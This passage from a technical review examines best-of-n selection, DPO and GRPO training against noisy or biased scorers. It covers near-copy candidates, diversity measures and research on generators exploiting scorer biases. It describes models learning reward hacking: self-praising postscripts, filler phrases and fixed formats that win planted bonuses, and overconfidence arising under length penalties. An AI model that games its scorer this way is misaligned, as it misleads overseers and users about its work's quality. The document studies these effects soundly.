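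Grading each answer five times also cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the new leads were probably weak evidence of which answer was better. Another version regraded just the top two answers, up to three times, whenever their scores were within 0.10 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. It reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 gradings per prompt instead of 20. Nearly every prompt had a tie, so this version rarely skipped regrading. It used fewer gradings because it regraded two answers instead of four and stopped earlier.

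None of these signals would detect a bias that the scorer applies with high confidence, such as overrating assertive answers. Checking a random sample of prompts catches noise less efficiently than these signals do, but it can find such a bias.

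## What does selection achieve when the candidates are near copies?

Selection achieves little when the candidates are near copies, because the best is hardly better than the rest. A generator that answers the cough question eight times will often make the same points each time, so the eight answers are similar in quality. Their scores still differ a little, so the program selects the highest-scoring one.

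### How much can the best of several similar texts gain?

Let each candidate's quality have two parts, one that all candidates for the prompt share and one of its own:

$$q_i=m+\sigma_q\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,S+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,U_i\right)\qquad\qquad s_i=q_i+\sigma_z Z_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of candidate $i$, $s_i$ is its score and $m$ is the average quality over all prompts. The shared part $S$, the individual part $U_i$ and the noise $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if the candidates' qualities are independent and 1 if all the candidates are equally good.

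The shared part moves every candidate up or down together, so selection can only act on the individual part. The expected gain over an average candidate is

$$e_n\,\sigma_q\sqrt{1-\rho}\ \text{ with a perfect scorer}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e_n\,\sigma_q^2(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2(1-\rho)+\sigma_z^2}}\ \text{ with a noisy one,}$$

where $e_n$ is again the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, 1.42 for n = 8. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, eight candidates give these values:

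| $\rho$ | Gain with a perfect scorer | Gain with the noisy scorer | Noise as a share of the variance in score differences | Winner's lead in score over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 50% | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.58 | 67% | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 91% | 1.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 99% | 1.43 |

As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.9, the gain in quality from selecting with the noisy scorer falls by 87%, but the winner's lead in score falls by only a quarter. A developer watching the scores would hardly notice that selection had lost most of its benefit.

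Drawing more candidates of the same kind, or grading each one more times, doesn't help much. At $\rho=0.9$, drawing 64 candidates instead of eight raises the gain from 0.14 to 0.22. With eight candidates, grading each one ten times raises the gain to 0.32, and even a perfect scorer would raise it to at most 0.45.

The model assumes that the scorer's errors on each candidate are independent. But a judge that misreads a passage may misread it in every copy, and these shared errors cancel out when the copies are compared. If the noise were also correlated at 0.9, the gain would be 0.32. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, since Yagubyan found that scores vary even when a judge grades the same text again.

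A similar rule holds when texts are judged only as adequate or inadequate. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) shows that the benefit of a better selector is proportional to $q$, the share of pairs in which exactly one text is adequate. Raising a selector's accuracy on those pairs from 60% to 90% increases the share of selected texts that are adequate by 15 percentage points if $q$ is 50%, but by only 3 if $q$ is 10%.

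Verifier noise is especially harmful when nearly all the candidates are wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had a model with about a billion parameters write 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time. Selection with a perfect verifier raised this to 77.2%, but flipping 10% of the verdicts at random cut it to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. If only one of the 32 answers is right and 10% of verdicts are flipped, about three wrong answers also pass, and a random choice among the passing answers finds the right one 27% of the time. If half the answers are right, the same procedure picks a right one about 90% of the time.

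### A gain confined to disagreements

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) measured how much a selector gains when the candidates within some sets differ and those within others don't. The tasks came from a small programming language for changing strings, such as names or dates. Each task gave two input-output examples, and the generator, a version of Qwen3-4B, wrote eight candidate programs to match them.

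An exact checker ran the programs and discarded any that failed on the two examples. The remaining programs could still behave differently on other inputs. A critic, trained from the same base model, estimated how likely each one was to work in general, and the program with the highest estimate was selected. The checker then tested that program on further examples that neither the generator nor the critic had seen.

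Over six different splits of the examples, with 200 tasks each, using the critic to pick a survivor raised the success rate by 9.1 percentage points compared with picking without it. The whole gain came from the roughly one quarter of tasks where the survivors disagreed about the unseen examples. On those tasks, the success rate was 92.5% with the critic and 53.3% without.

As Strozzi acknowledges, selection can only help on tasks where the surviving candidates give different outputs. The size of the gain is more informative than where it occurs, but Strozzi chose the number of visible examples that produced the most disagreement. Survivors disagreed on 26.5% of tasks with two visible examples and on 10.5% with five. With five, picking without the critic solved 49.5% of tasks, and a perfect selector would have solved 52.5%.

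Because the study used an exact checker, its results apply only partly to prose. Two programs that give the same outputs are equally good by definition, so the checker scores them the same whatever their style. But a language model may give different scores to two essays that make the same points in different words. Similarity between candidates limits the possible gain for essays as it does for programs, but choosing between similar essays can also teach the generator a habit that doesn't help readers. The study also covers only one small model and one artificial language.

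A selector's advantage can also be hard to reproduce when few prompts offer a choice. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), a study of models that repair structured workflows, only 11 of 24 cases had more than one candidate. In the first training run, selection by a verifier led to 102 successes out of 160, compared with 69 when the model chose for itself. The verifier was clearly better in two of eight further runs, the model's own choice was clearly better in one, and the other five showed no detectable difference.

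### How training produces near copies

Training on winners makes the next set of candidates more alike, even with a perfect scorer. The best of eight normal draws has 37% of the variance of a single draw. If $\rho$ for quality starts at 0.5 and each new generator exactly reproduces the winners' spread, $\rho$ rises to about 0.73 after one round and 0.88 after two. Real updates are smaller, so the change would take longer.

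In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained Mistral-7B on its own correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems. They used six rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model's answers became less varied over the rounds, and the decline was steeper when it sampled 50 answers per problem than when it sampled 10.

Strozzi also retrained the generator twice on its own correct programs. With eight attempts per task, retraining raised the share of easier tasks with at least one correct program from 46% to 53%. But with 64 attempts, the original generator reached 68% and the retrained one only 61.5%. The original overtook the retrained one in all four repetitions of the training, on both easier and harder tasks. Survivors disagreed less often as training went on, so the critic had less to choose between.

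Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) found that rewards within a group became less varied as the generator concentrated on fewer answers. According to *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026), GRPO disproportionately reinforced wordings that had only a marginal advantage, which made replies similar in both meaning and sentence structure. This is the expected result of dividing small score differences by their standard deviation, though the paper doesn't isolate that cause.

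With pass-or-fail rewards, this narrowing stops when all the candidates in a group get the same score. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) estimates that 85% of groups in its programming experiments gave no update at the worst point of training. A scorer that grades prose on a fine scale is less likely to give identical scores, so the narrowing can continue.

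But a scorer is often not the main cause of narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. The study drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the share of the base model's variety that remained after each stage.

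| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained on reasoning from two other models | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, trained on broader sources | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

Most of the Think version's loss of variety came from imitating two other models, before any scorer was involved. A loop that fine-tunes a generator on its own winning outputs imitates just one model, so a similar loss seems likely. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept most of the variety but were 50–61% accurate on school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think.

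Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained in one programming test, while 83% remained in a test of following instructions. Training is meant to remove wrong answers, so a fall in variety doesn't by itself show that a loop has gone wrong.

Generators don't always produce too little variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the human data they should match. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), repeated DPO strengthened traits such as a fixation on luck, sometimes to an extreme, while the measured spread of the model's word choices initially rose. A generator can therefore acquire a strong habit while its outputs still look varied.

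### Near-identical winners and losers

Near copies cause a different problem in DPO. For a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log\,\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the generator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. Only the gap between the two terms matters. If training halves the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to a tenth, the loss improves even though the generator now produces the winner less often.

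When two texts begin with the same words, the probabilities of those words cancel out, so the pair gives the generator no direct training signal about the opening. If the texts are similar throughout, most of the remaining update may cancel too. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO changed the already narrow Think version so little.

Training on near copies can make the winner less likely. Pal and colleagues (2024) were among the first to report this, and they proposed an extra term in the loss to hold the winner's probability up. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, then reproduced the fall with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. The update contrasts "No"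 with "Never", so their shared negative meaning cancels out, and the remaining difference can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

The same thing happened with longer answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced such failures to pairs that the model represents similarly, and gave a score for finding them:

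$$\text{CHES}=\left\langle H^+,H^-\right\rangle-\left\lVert H^+\right\rVert^2$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the winner and the loser. The score's first term is large when the two sums point the same way, and its second term subtracts the squared size of the winner's sum. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term like the one Pal and colleagues proposed.

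Later papers confirm the effect but disagree about how much it matters. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both winners and losers fell on test prompts as well as training prompts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests another cause. Training on a single pair raised the winner's probability as intended, but in a larger dataset, updates from one pair also affected similar texts in other pairs.

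*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that some of the fall in winners' probability is a normal part of learning. Winners often start out among the generator's most probable texts, and a complex task may require the generator to spread that probability over more good answers. Razin and colleagues also consider the fall harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers. To check this, a developer has to sample new texts and see what replaced the winners.

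It is easy to produce preference pairs by accident whose two texts differ too little. *DCRM* (2025) notes that the original DPO work drew both texts from the same model. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) found pairs with identical winners and losers in a public dataset for training reasoning models. Removing repeated questions and pairs with the same final answer left 1,659 of the 3,000 samples.

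A common precaution is to pair the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with four answers per prompt for a Japanese model. This widens the score gap, but at $\rho=0.9$ in the model above, only 9% of that gap is a difference in quality on average. Choosing a worse loser also has limited value. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the winner's quality matters most, and that wider contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with better winners.

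### Can different words hide the same text?

The simplest measures of similarity count shared word sequences, so they can fail to detect texts that say the same thing in different words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of n-word sequences. For eight identical answers with no repeated word pairs within each one, Distinct-2 is 1/8. If the generator rewords the same advice eight times without reusing any pair of words, Distinct-2 is 1. Self-BLEU compares the word sequences in each text with those in the others, so a high value means low variety.

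Embeddings turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so rewordings usually end up close together. But texts that differ only in one important fact often do too. "See a doctor within three weeks" and "see a doctor within three months" share a topic and most of their words, but the second could lead to a dangerous delay. To detect such differences, a program has to compare claims, for example by having a language model list what each text asserts or judge whether one contradicts the other.

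| Measure | Same advice in new words | Same words with one changed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | Looks varied | Looks like a copy |
| Embeddings | Usually looks like a copy | Often looks like a copy |
| Claims | Looks like a copy | Looks different, if the model notices the change |

Karouzos and colleagues found that word-based and embedding-based measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. For stories by the Think version of Olmo 3, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another embedding-based measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, while 16 from the trained model were only as varied as about 2.6.

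But a model trained to detect contradictions still often classified the trained model's stories as contradicting each other, so they may have told different plots in a similar style. A language model judge preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, so someone reading only one story might well be better off with the trained model's.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured variety by labelling what stories were about and checking how evenly they spread over the labels. Instruction-tuned models were far less varied than their base models by this measure too, and the larger ones were generally the least varied. This method is easier to interpret than embeddings, but it detects only differences that the labels cover.

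A measure also becomes less reliable once the generator is trained to satisfy it. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them. The loop penalised questions that shared too many words with others in the same batch. The penalty fell over time, but the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits could return as one about cars and wheels.

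Some of that rise may have occurred because there were more old questions to match. However, when Li and colleagues instead penalised questions with similar solution methods, including ones from earlier rounds, the share fell from 59% to 53%. They compared methods by translating each question into a short program, which works for mathematics but has no obvious equivalent for essays.

### Removing copies, changing the source or skipping the prompt

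Removing exact copies doesn't make the best candidate better, but it reduces grading and can slow the loss of variety in the generator's output. Suppose five of eight candidates are the same text, the other three are all different, and all eight are equally good. If the noise in the scores is independent, the repeated text is selected 5/8 of the time. If the program removes the extra copies first, that text is selected only 1/4 of the time, so rarer texts have more influence on training. For near copies, the program should compare claims before deleting anything, or it may delete the only version without a mistake.

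Qin and colleagues went further and chose training examples for their variety. They pooled answers from all earlier rounds, removed outliers and repeatedly added the answer that differed most from those already chosen. Without the outlier filter, accuracy fell, probably because some of the most unusual answers were bad. With 50 answers per problem, the full method raised the distinct-sequence measure for correct answers to school mathematics problems from 0.31 to 0.45, with almost no change in accuracy.

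But the extra variety didn't help the model solve more problems. The share it solved at least once in 50 attempts went from 97.5% to 97.2%, and on a harder set it fell from 60.6% to 58.6%. The method evidently preserved different ways of writing solutions, but there is no sign that it preserved solutions the model would otherwise have lost.

Another response is to vary the prompt. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) pooled answers to a question with answers to rephrased versions of it. Groups in which every answer got the same reward became less common, by 18.6% for one small model and 13.8% for another. The answers also differed more in meaning. For prose, a rephrased prompt may ask for something slightly different, so the scorer should grade every answer against the original prompt.

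Using several models should make the candidates differ more. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) repeatedly trained groups of very small models on their collective output. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but over ten rounds a group of four did best with the same total data and computing power. The experiment had no scorer and its models were very small, so it supports using several models more than it supports any particular number. In a scored loop, one model may win most comparisons, and the generator would then learn that model's habits along with its strengths.

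If the candidates remain alike, the program can skip the prompt. The spread of their scores is a poor guide to when to skip. As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.9 in the model above, the standard deviation of the candidates' quality falls from 1 to 0.32, but that of their scores falls only from 1.41 to 1.05. Comparing the texts themselves, as Chen and colleagues do for groups with similar scores, tests more directly whether the candidates are alike.

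Skipping these prompts also leaves any fault that the candidates share. Karouzos and colleagues found that on questions about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models kept repeating the same misconception. Such a prompt needs an answer from another source, since the generator can't learn to correct an error from near copies that all contain it.

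## How does a generator come to imitate high-scoring style?

A generator comes to imitate a high-scoring style because answers in that style win more often, and training on the winners makes the style more common. This can happen even when the scorer gives quality twice as much weight as style. Suppose the score is

$$\text{score}=q+0.5\,s$$

where $q$ is the quality of an answer and $s$ is the strength of a style feature, such as a confident tone, that can change while the substance stays the same. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_s$, the winner of eight candidates exceeds the average candidate by

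$$\frac{e_8\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+0.25\,\sigma_s^2}}\ \text{ in quality}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5\,e_8\,\sigma_s^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+0.25\,\sigma_s^2}}\ \text{ in style,}$$

where $e_8$ is about 1.42, as before. With $\sigma_s=1$, the gains are:

| Standard deviation of quality | Gain in quality | Gain in style | Share of the winner's lead in score that comes from style |
|---|---|---|---|
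| 1 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.32 | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.42 | 100% |

Every row uses the same scorer. As the candidates become more alike in quality, style determines the outcome of more comparisons, until the result is the same as for the answers that differed only in how engaging their voice was.

### From one round to the next

Training on the winners changes where the next round starts. Suppose the new generator reproduces the winners' average and spread for both quality and style, but combines the two at random. Quality has more influence on which answer wins, so selection narrows it faster. After one round, the variance of quality has fallen by half and the variance of style by only an eighth. If both distributions stay roughly normal, four rounds go like this:

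| Round | Gain in quality | Gain in style | Average style so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 2.80 |

By the third round, style is improving faster than quality. The texts still get better in every round, because adding style doesn't reduce quality in this model. The result also depends on quality and style being combined at random. Winners with higher quality tend to have a little less style, since they needed less of it to win, and a generator that reproduced this pattern would keep the ratio of gains at two to one.

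OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a similar case in deployed models, which kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had used a reward for playful style to train a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This reward favoured outputs with creature words over others for the same task in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as under other settings.

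The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but during training the words "goblin" and "gremlin" also became more common outside that setting, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the models' outputs then became training data. OpenAI found many uses of both words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy setting but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison didn't hold the rest of the text fixed. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in general, which is what the reward was for. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but didn't report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the reward.

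### Planting a known style bonus

Developers rarely know in advance which styles their scorer overrates, so Wang and colleagues planted known biases in theirs, as described earlier. In their training environment, CHERRL, Qwen3-4B trains with GRPO, and its reward is a clean score from 0 to 1 plus the 0.5 bonus. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, gives the clean score and also serves as the second judge, which awards the bonus.

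Most of the features were obvious to any reader. The bonus for certain words led the generator to repeat "empower" when it trained on general instructions and to close with "feel free" when it trained on medical conversations. The bonus for tone rewarded blessings and other warm closing phrases. The generator praised itself by claiming in a postscript that its answer met the user's needs. For general instructions, the format bonus rewarded a strict three-part structure.

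The researchers considered the generator to have started exploiting a bonus at the first training step where two measures both reached a threshold. One was the average gap between the total score and the clean score. The other was the share of answers scoring at least 0.99 that contained the feature. They smoothed both measures over five training steps.

The researchers tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), and took the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset. A gap of 0.10 means the second judge found the feature in 20% of all answers. They also used these onsets to test an agent that looks for hacking in training logs.

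Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset reached an onset:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 threshold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Medical | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| General | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| General | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
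| General | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

In the other two, the total score and the clean score stayed close throughout, probably because the feature was too rare for the generator to find in time. If one answer in a thousand has a feature, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain it, so GRPO seldom has an example to reinforce. Wang and colleagues expect longer training would eventually produce the same exploitation, but they haven't tested this.

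### Why do some styles spread sooner?

Wang and colleagues argue that a style spreads sooner if it already tends to appear in good answers. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any onset:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid T))}{P(B\mid \text{not }T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid \text{not }T))}$$

$B$ means that an answer has the feature, and $T$ means that its clean score is above 0.5. If 20% of good answers and a third of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 for good answers and 0.5 for poor ones, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups.

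The selection model shows why this should matter. If quality and style both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $r$, best-of-eight raises style by

$$\frac{e_8\,(r+0.5)}{\sqrt{1.25+r}}$$

With the bonus, best-of-eight selection raises the style by 0.91 for $r=0.3$, 0.64 for $r=0$ and 0.29 for $r=-0.3$. At $r=-0.5$ the rise is zero, because the style's association with poor answers cancels the bonus. Without a bonus, selection still raises the style by 0.43 at $r=0.3$, because the style tends to accompany good answers.

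The six runs only weakly support this explanation. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but six runs in random order would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Much of the pattern comes from self-praise, which had the lowest odds ratio and the latest onset in both datasets. Some other property of self-praise could explain both late onsets. Rarity is an obvious candidate, which an odds ratio doesn't measure. None of the ratios is far above 1, so the runs are better evidence that styles found mostly in poor answers spread late than that styles found mostly in good answers spread early.

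Wang and colleagues say that the relationship also held when they changed the size of the bonus, but their figures contradict this. With a bonus of 0.3, the format feature had a higher odds ratio than the medical wording (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against 133). The same pattern appeared with a bonus of 1.0, where the odds ratios were 0.95 and 0.87 and the onsets were steps 262 and 70.

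Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 had a clearer effect, moving the onset of the medical wording from step 133 to step 70.

Once exploitation had begun, the feature usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% of answers to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. It was also the hardest feature to produce. When asked for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words 100% of the time, the tone 98.7%, self-praise 95% and the format 66%. This difficulty is consistent with the slow spread, although only one of the six runs involved a feature this hard to produce.

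### What did the style cost?

After training, Wang and colleagues tested the models without the planted bonus. They used IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, for the models trained on general instructions, and HealthBench for those trained on medical conversations.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
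| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for tone | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The medical model trained with a bonus for self-praise ended 11.3 points below the one trained on the clean score and 6.7 points below where it started. With the bonuses for words and tone, the medical model improved slightly, but by less than half as much as with the clean score. On general instructions, each of the three bonuses left the model worse than before training.

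Some of this damage would not have shown up on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers. Training on general instructions with the self-praise bonus gave a score of 10.5, against 8.5 without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge favours the same habits. On WritingBench, the self-praising model scored lower, at 3.9 against 4.4 for the one trained on the clean score.

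The planted bonus equaled half the range of the clean score, and most real biases are probably smaller and harder to separate from one another. Two of the researchers checked the clean judge by grading answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Each combination was run only once, so small differences in the test results could be chance, but the losses from self-praise are large and appear in both datasets.

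### When a correction moves the problem

A developer who notices that a scorer overrates long answers may penalize length, but this gives the scorer's other biases more influence. Suppose the score is quality plus half of each of two independent styles, length and confidence, where each style has a standard deviation of 1 and quality has a standard deviation of 0.2. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers raises each style by 0.97 on average. If the developer removes length from the score, confidence rises by 1.32 instead.

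The gain in quality also grows, from 0.08 to 0.11, so the correction still helps on balance in this example. It would do harm if the extra confidence made answers worse, or if length had helped predict quality.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where a correction shifts the generator towards another unwanted feature without improving the texts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four training runs at each setting.

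| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

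The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But with the larger penalty, the model answered far fewer trivia questions correctly, while its stated confidence rose slightly. A developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the difference. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy with the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

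Lamparth and colleagues believe that the penalty encouraged the model to drop hedges, which take up space, and that the reward model already gave confident answers higher scores. They didn't directly test whether this preference drove the change. Stated confidence rose by only four percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from giving more wrong answers. The penalty may have damaged the model's recall of facts in some other way. The experiment also covers only one generator, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

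The paper's theory explains why testing a corrected scorer on a fixed set of answers can miss such effects. In one example, the score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the developer removes length. If the starting generator's features follow a joint normal distribution and training has a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the correction changes the average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta}\qquad\qquad\Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}$$

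If the generator's longer answers hedge more, length and confidence have a negative covariance, and removing length from the score raises confidence. If its longer answers are also better, removing length lowers quality. Both covariances depend on the generator, so answers from other models may not reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a corrected scorer can lead to success, substitution or plain harm depending on the generator, even when its results on a fixed test set are identical. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough about the trained generator's other features to tell these outcomes apart.

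### A length correction under best-of-n

The same paper tests whether existing length corrections still work under best-of-n selection. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models chose one, with and without a correction. The prompts came from AlpacaEval (general requests) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

One correction fits a smooth curve of score against length over all the answers and subtracts it from the scores. On the general requests, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 with all prompts pooled. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a slight tendency to score longer answers higher became a stronger tendency to score shorter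 ones higher. This is probably because some prompts call for longer answers than others, so a curve fitted across prompts can be wrong for answers to a single prompt.

The correction lowered the length-adjusted win rate of the chosen answers for two reward models, raised it for two and left it unchanged for one. All the changes were within two percentage points. On the mathematics problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the others' accuracy changed by less than a point.

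A different correction removes the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones. On the general requests, it reduced the preference for longer answers to the same prompt in all five models and improved the choices for four of them. For the fifth, the corrected choices won only 46.2% of comparisons. This shows that a correction can look good on pooled data and fail in selection. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence or any other style in this test, so it doesn't establish where the selection pressure went.

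### Is style part of quality?

Headings can help a reader find the warning signs in an answer about a cough, and a worried patient may want a reassuring tone. If a style helps readers as much as the scorer's bonus implies, the bonus is not a bias, and a generator that adopts the style has improved. Length can be useful too, and Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information. In another study they cite, two methods of removing a scorer's length preference more than doubled its failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

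Given this objection, we can't treat every change in style as damage, but a constant bonus is still unjustified because a style can stop being useful long before the scorer stops rewarding it. Suppose an amount $s$ of a style is worth $0.5s-0.1s^2$ to readers. Near $s=0$, adding style is worth 0.5 per unit, the same as the scorer's bonus. The value of adding more then falls, and beyond $s=2.5$ it makes the text worse. In the four-round example, average style passes that point in the fourth round, while the scorer still gives 0.5 for every unit. The longer medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment may be a real case, since they were more complete than the originals but worse overall.

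CHERRL mostly avoids the objection by rewarding features that have little value to readers. This makes its results easier to interpret but less informative about headings, detail or warmth, because how much of these is useful depends on the prompt and the reader.

### Testing form and content separately

Comparing the scores of answers with and without a style feature can be misleading. If answers with headings also tend to be more accurate, they will score higher even if the scorer ignores headings. One solution is to have a language model add or remove the headings in each answer and change nothing else. However, the model may also correct typos or improve the grammar.

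In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) rewrite each answer twice, because a rewrite meant to change one feature can change others too. Suppose a scorer adds 0.2 for headings and subtracts 0.3 for typos, and an answer with both scores 0.6. A rewrite that removes the headings also fixes the typos, so it scores 0.7, which makes it look as if headings lower the score. A second rewrite puts the headings back and scores 0.9. Neither rewrite has typos, so the 0.2 difference between them is the effect of the headings.

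For an answer $y$ that has the feature, the estimate is

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the score and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ rewrites $y$ to have the feature ($w=1$) or not ($w=0$). Reber and colleagues prove that averaging such differences gives the right answer if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score. Confidence could break the first condition. Making an answer more confident may delete a real caveat, and the reverse rewrite may add a vague one instead.

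Clear instructions help with this but don't guarantee that the content stays the same. The rewriting instructions in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) allow changes only to word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, and forbid any change to facts, numbers, arguments or conclusions. But *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that a rewriting model sometimes turned "30%" into "roughly 30%". Even human annotators often disagreed about whether a rewrite had kept the meaning. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), experts checked whether the rewrites used in the tests preserved the scientific substance and differed mainly in presentation.

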